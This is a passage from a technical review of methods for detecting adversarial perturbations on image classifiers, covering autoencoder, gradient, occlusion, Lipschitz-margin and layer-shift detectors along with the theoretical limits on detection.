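In a layer of 1,000 units, about ten should have a p-value below 0.01 by chance. If 40 do, the input is suspicious even if the layer's average response is normal. A small perturbation can therefore produce a large score if it affects many units slightly or a few units in an unusual way.

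This worked well on simple images. At ε = 0.01, or 2.6 grey levels, scanning the first layer's activations gave an AUC of 1.00 for FGSM on MNIST and 0.97 on Fashion-MNIST. The ordinary mean reconstruction error gave 0.73 and 0.63, and scanning the individual pixel errors gave 0.98 and 0.67. The plain backgrounds probably help, because even a slight change is unusual in a corner that is black in nearly every clean image.

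The smallest perturbation Cintas and colleagues report for photographs is ε = 0.10, or about 26 grey levels, on CIFAR-10. The AUC there was only 0.76, compared with 0.90 at ε = 0.15 and 0.97 at ε = 0.20. Since the AUC falls as the perturbation shrinks, there is little reason to expect good results at one or two grey levels.

The signal also disappeared quickly inside the autoencoder. On Fashion-MNIST, the AUC for FGSM fell from 0.97 in the first convolutional layer to 0.53 in the second and 0.51 in the third. In the classifiers that Wójcik and colleagues studied, the later layers were usually the most informative. The difference probably arises because the attacker optimised the perturbation against the classifier, so the classifier's later layers amplify it, while the autoencoder's narrow middle discards it as noise.

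### Anomalies in the latent space

The same problem affects detectors that look for anomalies in an autoencoder's internal code, or latent space. Matsumura and colleagues placed ten fixed centres in a 128-dimensional latent space, one for each CIFAR-10 class, and trained the encoder to put each clean image near the centre of its class. An input's score is its squared distance from the nearest centre plus a tenth of its squared reconstruction error. They hoped an adversarial image would land far from every centre even when its reconstruction error was small.

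The only attack tested was PGD at 8/255. When the attacker targeted the classifier alone, the variational version flagged 11.08% of attacked images and 9.19% of clean ones. With a stricter threshold, the rates were 1.14% and 0.97%. A second version, whose training penalises codes that change quickly with the input, flagged 6.08% of attacked images and 5.38% of clean ones. All of these results are close to chance, even though 8/255 is well above the smallest perturbation that fools an undefended classifier.

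The variational version's detection rate rose to 30.10% when the attacker also optimised the perturbation through the autoencoder. A perturbation has to change the code to fool a classifier that sees only reconstructions, and that change makes it easier to detect. The score also misses attacks that move a cat's code to the dog centre, because it uses the nearest centre regardless of what the classifier predicts.

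### Students that imitate the classifier

*Unsupervised adversarial attack detection via student–teacher-based anomaly detection* (Rojas, 2025) removes the decoder. Ten small student networks learn to predict a classifier's features from patches of clean images. The detector's score combines the students' average error with how much their predictions differ. An attack changes the classifier's features in ways the students were not trained to predict, so both the error and the differences should rise.

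Rojas compared the students with three other detectors. Two, Mahalanobis distance and local intrinsic dimensionality, used FGSM examples in training. The third, by Wang and colleagues, uses the discriminator from an image-generating system. The discriminator is a network trained to tell real images from generated ones and to name their class. The detector's score falls if the image looks unreal or the discriminator disagrees with the classifier's prediction.

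The table shows each detector's average detection rate over false positive rates from 0% to 20%. Random guessing would score 10%. The attack is PGD, and the test includes attacked images that failed to fool the classifier.

| Images and budget | Classifier accuracy | Students | Mahalanobis distance | Local intrinsic dimensionality | Discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, L2 0.25 | 99% | 77% | 13% | 12% | 9% |
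| SVHN, L2 0.25 | 70% | 14% | 24% | 31% | 30% |
| SVHN, 4/255 | 26% | 53% | 39% | 32% | 61% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.25 | 37% | 13% | 31% | 37% | 50% |
| CIFAR-10, 4/255 | 5% | 23% | 48% | 27% | 77% |
| ImageNet, L2 2 | 0% | 10% | 49% | 19% | not tested |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 0% | 11% | 67% | 21% | not tested |

On MNIST, the students detected a change of about two grey levels, which rarely fooled the classifier. On ImageNet, they performed at chance against a change of 1.3 grey levels, which reduced the classifier's accuracy to zero. Rojas suggests that varied photographs make the classifier's features harder to imitate and that larger students might do better. As with pixel reconstruction, if the students already make large errors on clean photographs, a small attack adds little to those errors.

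The discriminator did best on CIFAR-10 at both budgets. Like the capsule detector, it checks whether the image fits the predicted class, but it doesn't need to reconstruct the image. It was useless on MNIST at the smallest budget because the classifier's answers were still correct, so the images still fit their predicted classes. On CIFAR-10, its average detection rate fell from 77% at 4/255 to 55% at 64/255, probably because the larger perturbations misled the discriminator too.

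## Which signs of an attack remain when the perturbation is small?

Even a small perturbation must change the classifier's output to do harm, so a detector can look for signs of the attack in the classifier's behaviour. If the attack has only just changed the output, another small change to the input will usually change it back. The input may also produce unusual activity in the classifier's internal layers.

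### How easily an adversarial example changes back

On Carlini and Wagner's CIFAR-10 network, causing the easiest misclassification took an average L2 change of about 0.21. With DeepFool's 2% overshoot, a perturbation of this size puts the example only 0.004 beyond the decision boundary.

Suppose an attack moves an image straight across the boundary and ends k times as far from the original as the boundary is. An autoencoder with removed fraction g then shortens the perturbation to 1 − g times its length. The image returns to its correct class if k(1 − g) is less than 1, which means

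g > 1 − 1/k

| Attack | Total movement (L2) | k | Removed fraction needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool with 2% overshoot | 0.214 | 1.02 | 2% |
| PGD, 2/255 | 0.43 | 2.05 | 51% |
| PGD, 8/255 | 1.74 | 8.3 | 88% |

The PGD figures are upper limits, because PGD does not take the shortest path to the boundary and moves partly parallel to it. Even so, the contrast is large. An autoencoder with a g of 0.2 would undo the DeepFool perturbation but probably not the PGD one at 8/255. Its reconstruction error would miss nearly all of these examples.

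The autoencoder's ordinary errors also help with detection. A CIFAR-10 reconstruction typically lies about 1.25 from its original, six times the original's distance to the boundary, but most of that movement is parallel to the boundary. If the direction were random, the part perpendicular to the boundary would typically be 1.25/√3072, or 0.023. A clean image 0.21 from the boundary would keep its class, but this random error alone would give an adversarial example 0.004 past the boundary a 43% chance of crossing back. Real reconstruction errors are more harmful than random ones because they remove edges and texture that the classifier may use.

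Some clean images also lie very close to a boundary. Any detector that looks for unstable answers will tend to flag them, and this is the main source of false positives for the methods that follow.

### MagNet's comparison of two predictions

Besides its reconstruction-error detector, MagNet has a detector for prediction shift. Feature squeezing works on the same principle but simplifies the image instead of reconstructing it. MagNet's version has four steps:

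1. Run the classifier on the input x to get a list of class probabilities, P.
2. Reconstruct x with the autoencoder and run the classifier on the result to get a second list, Q.
3. Calculate the Jensen-Shannon divergence between P and Q.
4. Flag the input if the divergence exceeds a threshold chosen on clean images.

The divergence compares each list with their average, M = (P + Q)/2:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ Pᵢ log(Pᵢ/Mᵢ) + ½ Σ Qᵢ log(Qᵢ/Mᵢ)

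It is 0 when the lists are identical and reaches its maximum, log 2 or about 0.69, when they have no class in common. These invented probabilities for a picture of a cat show how it behaves:

| Input | Before reconstruction | After reconstruction | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | cat 0.99, dog 0.01 | cat 0.97, dog 0.03 | 0.0027 |
| Altered image just past the boundary | cat 0.49, dog 0.51 | cat 0.95, dog 0.05 | 0.147 |
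| Altered image with a confident wrong answer | cat 0.001, dog 0.999 | cat 0.004, dog 0.996 | 0.0005 |

The example near the boundary has about 55 times the divergence of the clean image. The confident error has a lower divergence than the clean image, so any threshold that flags it would also flag the clean image.

MagNet's temperature setting makes some confident errors detectable. Suppose the dog logit leads the cat logit by 20 before reconstruction and by 12 after. The ordinary probability of "dog" is above 0.9999 both times. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 10 changes the two probabilities to 0.88 and 0.77, a difference the detector can measure. The setting does not help if reconstruction leaves the logits nearly unchanged.

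### Combining prediction shift with reconstruction error

Liu and colleagues built a detector, AEAE, around the idea that reconstruction error and prediction shift fail on different attacks. It uses one small autoencoder to measure both. For CIFAR-10, they measured prediction shift with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, Σ Pᵢ log(Pᵢ/Qᵢ), which has no upper limit and can change if the two predictions are swapped. For ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, they recorded only whether the predicted label changed.

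Each image therefore yields a pair of numbers. An isolation forest, trained on the pairs from 400 clean images and no adversarial examples, classifies new pairs as typical or unusual. It consists of 100 trees that repeatedly split the data at random points. An outlier takes fewer splits to separate from the other pairs than a typical pair does, because it has fewer close neighbors.

Reconstruction error separated PGD examples with ε = 0.1 from clean CIFAR-10 images but did not separate Carlini-Wagner examples. Prediction shift was small for clean images and PGD examples but larger for most of the Carlini-Wagner examples.

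The table gives the detection rates. The false positive rate was about 10%.

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Average L2 norm | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 0.1 | 5.41 | 100% |
| PGD, ε = 0.1 | 3.80 | 100% |
| DeepFool | 0.232 | 83% |
| Carlini-Wagner, κ = 0 | 0.164 | 79% |
| Carlini-Wagner, κ = 0.5 | 0.184 | 85% |
| Carlini-Wagner, κ = 1 | 0.166 | 83% |
| Carlini-Wagner, κ = 1.5 | 0.157 | 84% |

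A detection rate of about 80% for perturbations that average less than one grey level per value is far above what reconstruction error could achieve. But the test was small, with 100 clean images and the successful attacks on them. The Carlini-Wagner percentages are consistent with a total of 96 examples, which would make the gap between 79% and 85% six images. With ten false alarms among 100 clean images, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 18%.

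Liu and colleagues also report that AEAE detected every FGSM and PGD example at 8/255. Reconstruction error alone probably would not detect them all. Scaling their PGD perturbations down to that budget gives an L2 norm of about 1.2, for which the bell-curve model used earlier predicts a detection rate of about 70% (with g = 1 and 10% false positives). Prediction shift may have caught the rest, or reconstruction errors on their clean inputs may vary less than in the model. The rates they list for competing detectors match those of Aldahdooh and colleagues, who attacked a different classifier, so the comparison does not show that AEAE is better.

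AEAE did much worse on ImageNet, where it caught 60% to 84% of Carlini-Wagner examples and 61% of DeepFool examples. The tests included 50 clean images, and the reported precision (the share of flagged images that were adversarial) implies that the detector flagged about 23 of them in the Carlini-Wagner tests. At a false positive rate of 46%, a detection rate of 60% is not much better than guessing. The autoencoder's average error was 2.5 times as large on ImageNet as on CIFAR-10, so its reconstructions may have changed the labels of many clean photographs.

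AEAE needs only 503 kilobytes of storage. It took about 0.2 seconds to process a CIFAR-10 image, and it requires running the classifier a second time on every input.

### Confidence and its gradient

A detector can also look for low confidence without altering the input. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Detection Beyond Image Space*, measured a classifier's confidence, defined as the gap between its two highest logits, on 500 clean images and on attacked ones. Confidence was low for attacks that make very slight changes and high for PGD. Their two-stream detector, PACA, therefore looks for both pixel patterns and confidence patterns.

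To measure confidence, they calculate the loss −log p, where p is the probability of the predicted class, and take its gradient with respect to every pixel. With two classes, the size of this gradient is

(1 − p) × ‖∇m‖

where m is the gap between the two logits. At the boundary, p is 0.5 and the first factor is 0.5. When p is 0.999, the factor is 0.001. An input near the boundary therefore tends to have a much larger gradient, and the gradient forms an image that also shows which pixels affect the answer.

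The detector runs one network on the original picture and an identical one on the gradient image, then adds their scores. Chen and colleagues borrowed design ideas from steganalysis. They left out average pooling in the early layers because averaging neighbouring pixels suppresses faint noise, and they added shortcut connections that carry the faint signal past several layers.

The detector was trained on clean and adversarial images and tested on ImageNet photographs. The table compares its accuracy with that of SRM, a standard set of hand-designed steganalysis measurements. The DDN attack minimises the L2 norm of the perturbation, and EAD also penalises the L1 norm.

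| Attack | SRM | Two-stream detector |
|---|---|---|
| DDN | 65.6% | 91.5% |
| EAD | 74.8% | 89.2% |
| Carlini-Wagner, κ = 1 | 87.2% | 96.1% |
| PGD, ε = 0.03 | 99.7% | 99.3% |

Testing each stream alone shows that they are better at detecting different attacks. The gradient stream was 91.1% accurate on DDN and 68.5% on Carlini-Wagner, while the image stream was 76.2% and 92.2% accurate. A network given only the logits was less accurate than the gradient stream on both attacks, at 75.8% and 60.6%, so the gradient holds useful information beyond the confidence.

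The image stream's 92.2% on Carlini-Wagner is surprisingly high. The average L2 change in those examples was 0.143, or about a tenth of a grey level per value on a 224 by 224 image with pixel values from 0 to 1. Saving the picture as an 8-bit file would erase most changes this small. If Chen and colleagues tested unrounded images, their network could have learned to recognise fractional grey levels, and the result would be weak evidence of how well it detects attacks on stored files. This problem would affect the gradient stream's result on DDN less, since that result depends mainly on the classifier's response.

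The detector also needs examples of attacks for training. When Chen and colleagues trained on one attack and tested on another, their detector generalised much better than SRM, which often scored near the 50% expected from guessing. Detectors trained on EAD, or on another attack that limits the L1 norm, worked well on the other attacks.

### Covering part of the image

If an adversarial example is unstable, hiding a small part of it should often disturb the classifier's answer. In *Deep Learning Models Are Vulnerable, but Adversarial Examples Are Even More Vulnerable*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) slide a small dark square across a CIFAR-10 image. At each position they calculate the entropy of the classifier's class probabilities, −Σ pⱼ log₂ pⱼ, and they average the results. The entropy is 0 when the classifier is certain and 3.32 bits when it gives all ten classes equal probability.

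The detector's default threshold is 0.1 bits of entropy, which corresponds to a confidence of about 98.7% if only two classes have any probability. It therefore flags an image if the classifier becomes even slightly unsure when part of the picture is missing.

The next table shows results for a 7 by 7 square and a classifier with 96% accuracy. JSMA changes a few pixels by a large amount. BIM is an iterative attack much like PGD without the random starting point. The false positive rates follow from the reported precision and detection rates, given equal numbers of clean and attacked images.

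| Attack | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| JSMA | 97% | 5% |
| DeepFool | 95% | 15% |
| FGSM | 93% | 22% |
| PGD | 75% | 23% |
| BIM | 81% | 56% |

This pattern is consistent with the boundary argument. DeepFool stops just after the classifier's answer changes, and covering part of the resulting image usually changes the answer again. BIM and PGD push the image further into the wrong class, and the entropy scores of their images resemble those of clean images.

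Li and colleagues chose the best threshold separately for each attack, which is why the false positive rates differ so much. These figures are optimistic, because a defender does not know which attack is coming and must use one threshold for all of them. The method also depends on a good classifier. When the classifier was only 80.8% accurate, the detector's overall accuracy on DeepFool examples fell from 90% to 73.5%, because the classifier was also unsure about many clean images.

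Each position of the square requires another run of the classifier. A 7 by 7 square that moves one pixel at a time has 676 positions on a CIFAR-10 image. Larger steps require fewer runs but test fewer parts of the picture.

### Attacking the input again

Attacking an input is a more direct way to find out whether it lies near a decision boundary. A²D, an earlier detector of this type, measures how much perturbation is needed to change the classifier's answer and flags inputs that need unusually little. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* uses the same idea to provide a guarantee for a chosen L2 budget.

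The guarantee uses the classifier's Lipschitz constant, L, the largest factor by which the network can stretch any change in its input. It also uses the margin, q(x), which is the gap between the highest class score and the next highest. Suppose an attacker adds δ to an image x and changes the answer from cat to dog:

1. The cat score originally leads the dog score by at least q(x).
2. After the attack, the dog score leads by q(x + δ).
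3. The difference between the two scores has therefore moved by at least q(x) + q(x + δ).
4. The whole list of scores can move by at most L‖δ‖, and the difference between any two of them by at most √2 times that.

Putting these steps together gives

q(x + δ) ≤ √2 L‖δ‖ − q(x)

A successful attack with a small perturbation must therefore leave a small margin. The defender doesn't know q(x), but it is never negative, so flagging every input whose margin is at most √2 Lε catches every successful attack within the budget ε, whatever method the attacker used. This rule also flags every clean image with a margin that small.

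The test is fully certified on SortNet, a classifier whose design guarantees a Lipschitz constant of 1. On CIFAR-10 it caught every successful attack and wrongly flagged 10.5% of clean images at an L2 budget of 0.1, 31.5% at 0.3 and 58.5% at 0.5. SortNet's own robustness certificate, used as a detector, flagged 59% at 0.3. The difference is puzzling because both rules are equivalent to comparing the margin with √2 Lε, so they should flag the same images. The SortNet baseline may calculate the certified distance with a looser formula.

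Useful Lipschitz constants are not available for most ordinary classifiers, so the practical detector estimates one near each input. It runs a ten-step attack of size ε on the input z and obtains a new image z′. Writing q(z′) for the margin of the class originally predicted for z, so that it becomes negative if the prediction changes, the estimate is

L′ = (q(z) − q(z′)) / (√2 ε)

The detector flags z if q(z) + q(z′) ≤ √2 L′ε. Substituting the estimate into this test cancels q(z) and leaves q(z′) ≤ 0. The basic detector therefore flags an input exactly when the detector's own attack reaches a boundary. A second version adds a search for a nearby image with a larger margin. It flags every input that the basic version flags, and its false positive rates are almost identical.

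This also explains the false positives. If an attacker could push a clean image across a boundary, the defender's attack usually can too. The table shows the basic detector's results on an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier and on one trained on adversarial examples. The third column gives the success rate of the strongest attack in the same tests.

| L2 budget | Grey levels per value | Images the attack could fool | Clean images flagged | Clean images flagged after adversarial training |
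|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.23 | 11.4% | 15.3% | 4.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.46 | 26.1% | 29.5% | 7.0% |
| 0.3 | 1.4 | 80.7% | 74.8% | 18.0% |
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 98.5% | 92.7% | 29.8% |

On the ordinary classifier, the detector caught all the successful attacks in these tests, but at a budget of 0.2, slightly less than one grey level per value, it also flagged 55% of clean images. The method is practical only for perturbations well below one grey level, unless the classifier is more robust. After adversarial training, the basic detector caught 92% to 98% of successful PGD attacks at the listed budgets, with far fewer false alarms. The second version caught at least 99%.

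The guarantee for ordinary classifiers is also partial, because the estimate L′ can be too low. At these budgets, the basic detector both flagged and formally certified 63% to 83% of successful attacks. The appendix summarises its CIFAR-10 detection rate as 69% to 96%, which conflicts with the 100% in the main tables, so an independent test would be useful.

Results on ImageNet look better but are for even smaller perturbations. With a vision transformer, a newer type of image classifier, the second version of the detector caught 100% of attacks at an L2 budget of 0.1 with 3.6% false positives, while A²D caught 89.5% with 11.2%. A budget of 0.1 is about 0.07 grey levels per value on a 224 by 224 image. At a budget of 1.0, still less than one grey level per value, the false positive rate rose to 26.6%.

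Detection is even harder with L-infinity budgets. On CIFAR-10, the method detected every attack at 2/255 but also flagged 90.5% of clean images. An L-infinity budget allows every pixel value to change at once, and most clean images are within 2/255 of a decision boundary.

An attacker who exceeds the declared budget may evade detection. A perturbation several times larger than the budget can move the image so far into the wrong class that the defender's smaller attack no longer reaches a decision boundary.

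### Changes between the classifier's layers

Detectors that rely on unstable answers miss confident errors, so catching those errors requires another signal. *A Few Large Shifts* looks for layers where the network suddenly amplifies a perturbation. It first compares clean images with altered copies, calculating the average squared change in each layer's activations and dividing it by the previous layer's average. A ratio of 10 means the mean squared change grew tenfold at that layer.

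The normal range for each ratio comes from ordinary alterations such as cropping, flipping and random noise. On average across 12 combinations of image set and classifier, at least one ratio exceeded its range for 3.6% of the ordinary alterations and 87.5% of the attacks. For attacked images, the largest ratio accounted for 70% of the sum of all ratios, so an adversarial perturbation tends to grow abruptly at one or a few layers.

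In practice, a detector has no clean copy of the image to compare against, so it uses two indirect scores. One of them, recovery testing, uses small networks trained on clean images to reconstruct the activations of earlier layers from those of the last layer. If an attack changes the layers inconsistently, some reconstructions fail. The score is higher when the errors are large and when a few layers account for most of them.

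Logit-layer testing compares how much a slight transformation of the image changes the answer with how much it changes the internal activations. Leaving out small constants, the score is the average over a few learned transformations of

log(H × change in answer) − log(change in activations)

where H is the entropy of the original prediction. The score is high when the classifier is unsure and a slight transformation changes its answer much more than its internal activations.

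Recovery testing is the score that usually improves as the perturbation budget grows, because a larger perturbation disturbs the layers more. Logit-layer testing often gets worse, probably for the same reason that feature squeezing does.

The detector combines the scores by converting each to a standard normal scale, based on its distribution on clean images, and adding the squares. An unusually high or low value of either score therefore counts as suspicious. The table gives AUCs on CIFAR-10 for one classifier.

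| Attack | Recovery testing | Logit-layer testing |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 0.05 | 0.999 | 0.975 |
| PGD, ε = 0.02 | 0.969 | 0.986 |
| PGD, L2 budget of 0.6 | 0.951 | 0.972 |
| Square, a random-search attack | 0.854 | 0.975 |

The combined score reached 0.981 for the L2 attack, whose budget allows a change of at most 2.8 grey levels per value when spread evenly. This was the smallest budget tested that reduced the classifier's accuracy to exactly 0%. Budgets of 0.2 and 0.3 reduced accuracy to 6.2% and 0.7%, so these weaker attacks were nearly as damaging and might be harder to detect.

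Removing the entropy term from logit-layer testing reduced its AUC for PGD from 0.986 to 0.594, and removing the change in activations instead reduced it to 0.655. The score works only because it combines low confidence with an answer that changes more than the internal activations do.

The detector trains only on clean images, but needs separate sets of them to train its networks, learn the normal range of scores and choose a threshold. With a threshold chosen on 5,000 images to give 5% false positives, the rate on new images was 5.6%. The rate can rise when incoming images differ from those used for calibration. In five such cases, choosing a new threshold on suitable images brought it back to between 4.5% and 5.4%.

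The detector adds 2.6 million parameters to a CIFAR-10 classifier that has 1.7 million. Much smaller versions may be enough. In one CIFAR-100 test against PGD with ε = 0.02, a version with a quarter as many parameters as the classifier had an AUC of 0.996.

### Disagreement between two vision tasks

Self-driving cars often run several vision models on the same image. An object detector draws boxes around cars and pedestrians, while an instance segmentation model marks the pixels that belong to each one. In *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026) check whether the two models find the same objects in the same places.

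A box and a mask match if they have the same label and overlap enough. The consistency score is the harmonic mean of the share of boxes that have a match and the share of masks that have one. If one model finds ten objects, the other eight, and six match, the shares are 0.6 and 0.75 and the score is 0.67. A low score triggers the detector.

In one study, researchers attacked 11 models with PGD at 16/255 on 1,000 driving photographs and tested a detector that looks for disagreement between two models' outputs. Across 30 pairs of models, the detector's AUC was always above 0.85, usually above 0.95, and at best 0.999. It worked even when an attack on one model also harmed the other. For example, an attack on an object-detection model cut its score on a standard accuracy measure from 30.2 to 0.18 and that of a similar segmentation model from 19.8 to 1.5, but the two models made different mistakes,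 so their outputs still disagreed.

All of these attacks allowed perturbations of up to 16/255, so the results do not show how well the method handles smaller ones. The signal does not depend directly on pixel changes, which is promising. A weaker attack on one model may also leave the other unharmed, in which case the disagreement would remain. But an attack that hides a single distant pedestrian would barely change the average over a whole street scene. The method adds little computation for a car that already runs both models, but another system would have to add a second model.

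### Comparing the signals

The perturbation sizes in this table are not directly comparable, because the tests used different classifiers and attacks.

| Signal | Small perturbations on which it worked | Where it becomes weak | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction shift, combined with reconstruction error | Carlini-Wagner on CIFAR-10, L2 norm of about 0.16: 79% to 85% detected, about 10% false positives | Prediction shift: confident errors. The combination: ImageNet | One small autoencoder and a second classifier run |
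| Confidence gradient, combined with pixel patterns | DDN on ImageNet: 91% accuracy | Attacks unlike those in training | Two detector networks, a gradient calculation and attack examples for training |
| Occlusion | DeepFool on CIFAR-10: 95% detected, 15% false positives | BIM, PGD and inaccurate classifiers | One classifier run for every position of the square |
| Attacking the input again | L2 budget of 0.05 on CIFAR-10: 100% detected, 15% false positives | False positives above about half a grey level; misses beyond the declared budget | A ten-step attack on every input |
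| Recovery testing across layers | PGD on CIFAR-10, ε = 0.02: AUC of 0.97 | Usually smaller budgets | Extra networks for reconstructing the layers |
| Logit-layer testing | PGD on CIFAR-10, ε = 0.02: AUC of 0.99 | Often larger budgets | A few transformed copies of every image |
| Disagreement between tasks | None tested below 16/255 | Unknown for small budgets | A second vision model, unless the system already has one |

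## Is there a limit on how well any detector can do?

Two mathematical limits apply to every detector. The first depends on how much the distribution of perturbed images differs from that of clean ones. The second links detection to classification. Tramèr (2022) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that anyone with a detector that withstands every attack of a given size could use it to build a classifier that withstands every attack half that size.

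### The statistical limit

Let P be the distribution of clean inputs and Q the distribution of inputs that one particular attack produces. A detector flags every input in some set A, so its false positive rate is P(A) and its detection rate is Q(A). The total variation distance is the largest gap between the two probabilities over all possible sets S:

TV(P, Q) = max |Q(S) − P(S)|

The limit takes two lines to prove:

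1. The detection rate minus the false positive rate is Q(A) − P(A).
2. The maximum covers every set, including A, so Q(A) − P(A) ≤ TV(P, Q).

A detector that makes random choices is an average of detectors that don't, so it has the same limit. If the distance is 0.1, a detector with 5% false positives catches at most 15% of attacks, and no detector has an AUC above 0.595. The best detector flags every input that is more probable under Q than under P, and it reaches the limit. Statisticians often judge a test by the sum of its two error rates, as *Sparse Signal Detection in Heteroscedastic Gaussian Sequence Models* (2022) does. That sum can't be lower than 1 minus the distance.

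Nobody can calculate the total variation distance between clean and adversarial examples for real photographs, but any detector's detection rate minus its false positive rate gives a lower bound on it. On CIFAR-10, network invariant checking caught 97.2% of PGD examples with 10.1% false positives, so the distance for that attack on that classifier must be at least about 0.87. The attack had an L2 budget of 0.5, which is only 2.3 grey levels per value if spread evenly. The distance depends on the attack, so another attack with the same budget may have a much smaller one.

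### A known pattern in random noise

Suppose a camera photographs a fixed scene, and the pictures differ only by noise. The noise in each pixel value is independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. An attacker adds a pattern δ that the defender knows.

The best test subtracts the scene, multiplies each remaining value by the matching value of δ, adds up the products and divides by ‖δ‖, the L2 norm of the pattern. For clean pictures the result is normally distributed around 0, and for perturbed ones around ‖δ‖. The standard deviation is σ in both cases. The best threshold lies halfway between the two means, which gives

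TV = 2Φ(‖δ‖/2σ) − 1

If the pattern shifts each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values by one grey level and the noise has a standard deviation of two grey levels, a single value is nearly useless for detection, because the total variation distance is only 0.20. With all 3,072 values, ‖δ‖ is 55.4 grey levels and ‖δ‖/σ is about 28, so both error rates are below 10⁻⁴⁰. Just 62 values are enough to catch 97.5% of attacks with 2.5% false positives.

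As in the attack on a linear classifier, the pattern's contributions add up while the noise partly cancels, so the signal grows relative to the noise as the square root of the number of values. A test for the right pattern can therefore detect even a small perturbation.

*Attacking the Trusted Imagination* (2026) found a similar contrast in a world model, a system that predicts future video frames before it acts. Simple measures of size, such as the largest value, detected the tampering no better than chance. A score based on the model's denoiser had an AUC of 0.89 at the smallest budget and 1.00 at the two larger ones. These budgets can't be compared directly with pixel budgets.

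### An unknown pattern on a changing picture

A real defender doesn't know the attacker's pattern and has no copy of the scene to subtract. The earlier autoencoder example shows how much each of these gaps weakens detection. It again has g = 1, a clean residual of about six grey levels per value and a perturbation of one grey level. In the first two rows below, the clean residual behaves like independent normal noise.

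| What the defender knows | Test | AUC | Detection rate at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pattern and the noise level | Match the residual to the pattern | 1.00 | 100% |
| The noise level only | Mean squared residual | 0.79 | 33% |
| Neither, and the noise level differs between images | Mean squared residual | 0.52 | 6% |

In the second row, the mean square of 3,072 independent values varies by 2.6% from image to image, so a 3% rise is partly detectable. The last row uses the earlier assumption that clean errors vary by half their mean, which is about 20 times as much variation. These are calculated values, and real residuals are not independent, because they concentrate along edges.

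Not knowing the pattern makes detection harder, but often still possible. *High-Confidence Minimax Testing with Prescribed Errors* (2026) shows that if the pattern could point in any direction, ‖δ‖/σ must be of the order of d^(1/4) for fixed error rates, where d is the number of values. For a CIFAR-10 image, that is 7.4 times an unspecified constant. The camera example, at 28, is well above this. Adding up the squared differences from the known scene would detect the one-level shift with error rates of roughly one in 100,000.

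Variation between pictures makes detection even harder, and how much harder depends on the perturbation's pattern. Suppose the average brightness of photographs varies with a standard deviation of 30 grey levels, and nothing else in a picture gives a clue to its original brightness. If an attacker brightens every pixel value by one grey level, the total variation distance between original and altered pictures is 0.013, so even a defender who knows exactly what to look for can hardly beat chance. A checkerboard pattern of the same size is much easier to find, because neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values.

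The defender also knows something about the attack patterns, because the defender has the classifier whose gradient produced them. This helps explain why detectors that use the classifier's behaviour can succeed where reconstruction error fails.

A defender can also test many inputs together. In the last row of the table, the mean reconstruction error of about 3,000 images would detect 95% of attacked batches with 5% false positives, assuming the attacker perturbed every image in the batch. If only one in ten were perturbed, the batch would need about 300,000 images. *USAD* (2026), which tests batches statistically, lists among its limitations a low share of adversarial examples and harmless changes in the incoming data. A batch test also doesn't identify which images to reject.

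### Robust risk with detection

The total variation limit applies to one attack at a time. Tramèr's theorem needs a measure that covers every possible attack within a budget. He treats the classifier and detector as a single system f, which either gives a label or rejects the input, written ⊥. For an image x with correct label y, the system fails if either of these is true:

- It does not label the clean image correctly, or it rejects it.
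- Some image x̂ within distance ε of x gets a wrong label and is not rejected, so f(x̂) is neither y nor ⊥.

The robust risk with detection is the share of images on which the system fails. A rejected clean image counts as a failure, so a system cannot get a perfect score by rejecting everything.

Rejecting a perturbed image carries no penalty under this definition, even if the change is a thousandth of a grey level. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023) adds a penalty that depends on the size of the perturbation. A user who expects slight, harmless changes in ordinary images could use it to penalise a system for rejecting those images.

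### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

Tramèr's theorem starts with a system that has risk α on clean images and robust risk with detection β at distance ε. From it, anyone can construct a classifier, with no option to reject, that has risk at most α and robust risk at most β at distance ε/2. The classifier handles an input x̂ as follows:

1. Run the original system on x̂. If it gives a label, return that label.
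2. If it rejects x̂, search for an image x′ within ε/2 of x̂ that it accepts, and return the label of x′.
3. If there is no such image, return a random label.

To prove the theorem, suppose this classifier gives a wrong answer on some x̂ within ε/2 of a clean image x. There are three ways this could happen:

- The original system accepted x̂ and mislabelled it. Since x̂ is within ε of x, the system fails on x.
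- The search found an accepted image x′ with a wrong label. By the triangle inequality, d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε, so the system again fails on x.
- The search found nothing. But x itself is within ε/2 of x̂, so the system must have rejected the clean image, which also counts as a failure.

The original system therefore fails on every image where the new classifier fails, so the new classifier's risk is at most β. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

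The classifier is impractical because its search may have to cover about 10²⁹³¹ possible 8-bit images for a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10. But it needs no new training data, because it uses the original system unchanged.

The theorem also carries limits over from classifiers to detectors. If no classifier with a given clean accuracy can have a robust risk below β at distance ε, no detector with that clean accuracy can have one below β at 2ε. (Tramèr's text gives ε/2 for the detector, but the theorem implies 2ε.)

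### From a robust classifier to a robust detector

Conversely, a classifier with robust risk β at distance ε/2 yields a detector with robust risk at most β at distance ε. The detector rejects an input if the classifier gives a different label to any image within ε/2 of it.

Suppose the classifier correctly labels every image within ε/2 of a clean image x. The detector then finds only one label near x and accepts it. If the classifier mislabels a perturbed image x̂ up to ε away from x, the midpoint between x and x̂ is within ε/2 of both, so the classifier labels the midpoint correctly. The detector therefore finds two different labels near x̂ and rejects it. The argument requires such a midpoint, which always exists in the L2 and L-infinity norms.

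The new detector loses clean accuracy because it rejects every clean image within ε/2 of a decision boundary. It also needs an exhaustive search. The detector from the previous section that attacks its input again uses a ten-step attack instead of such a search.

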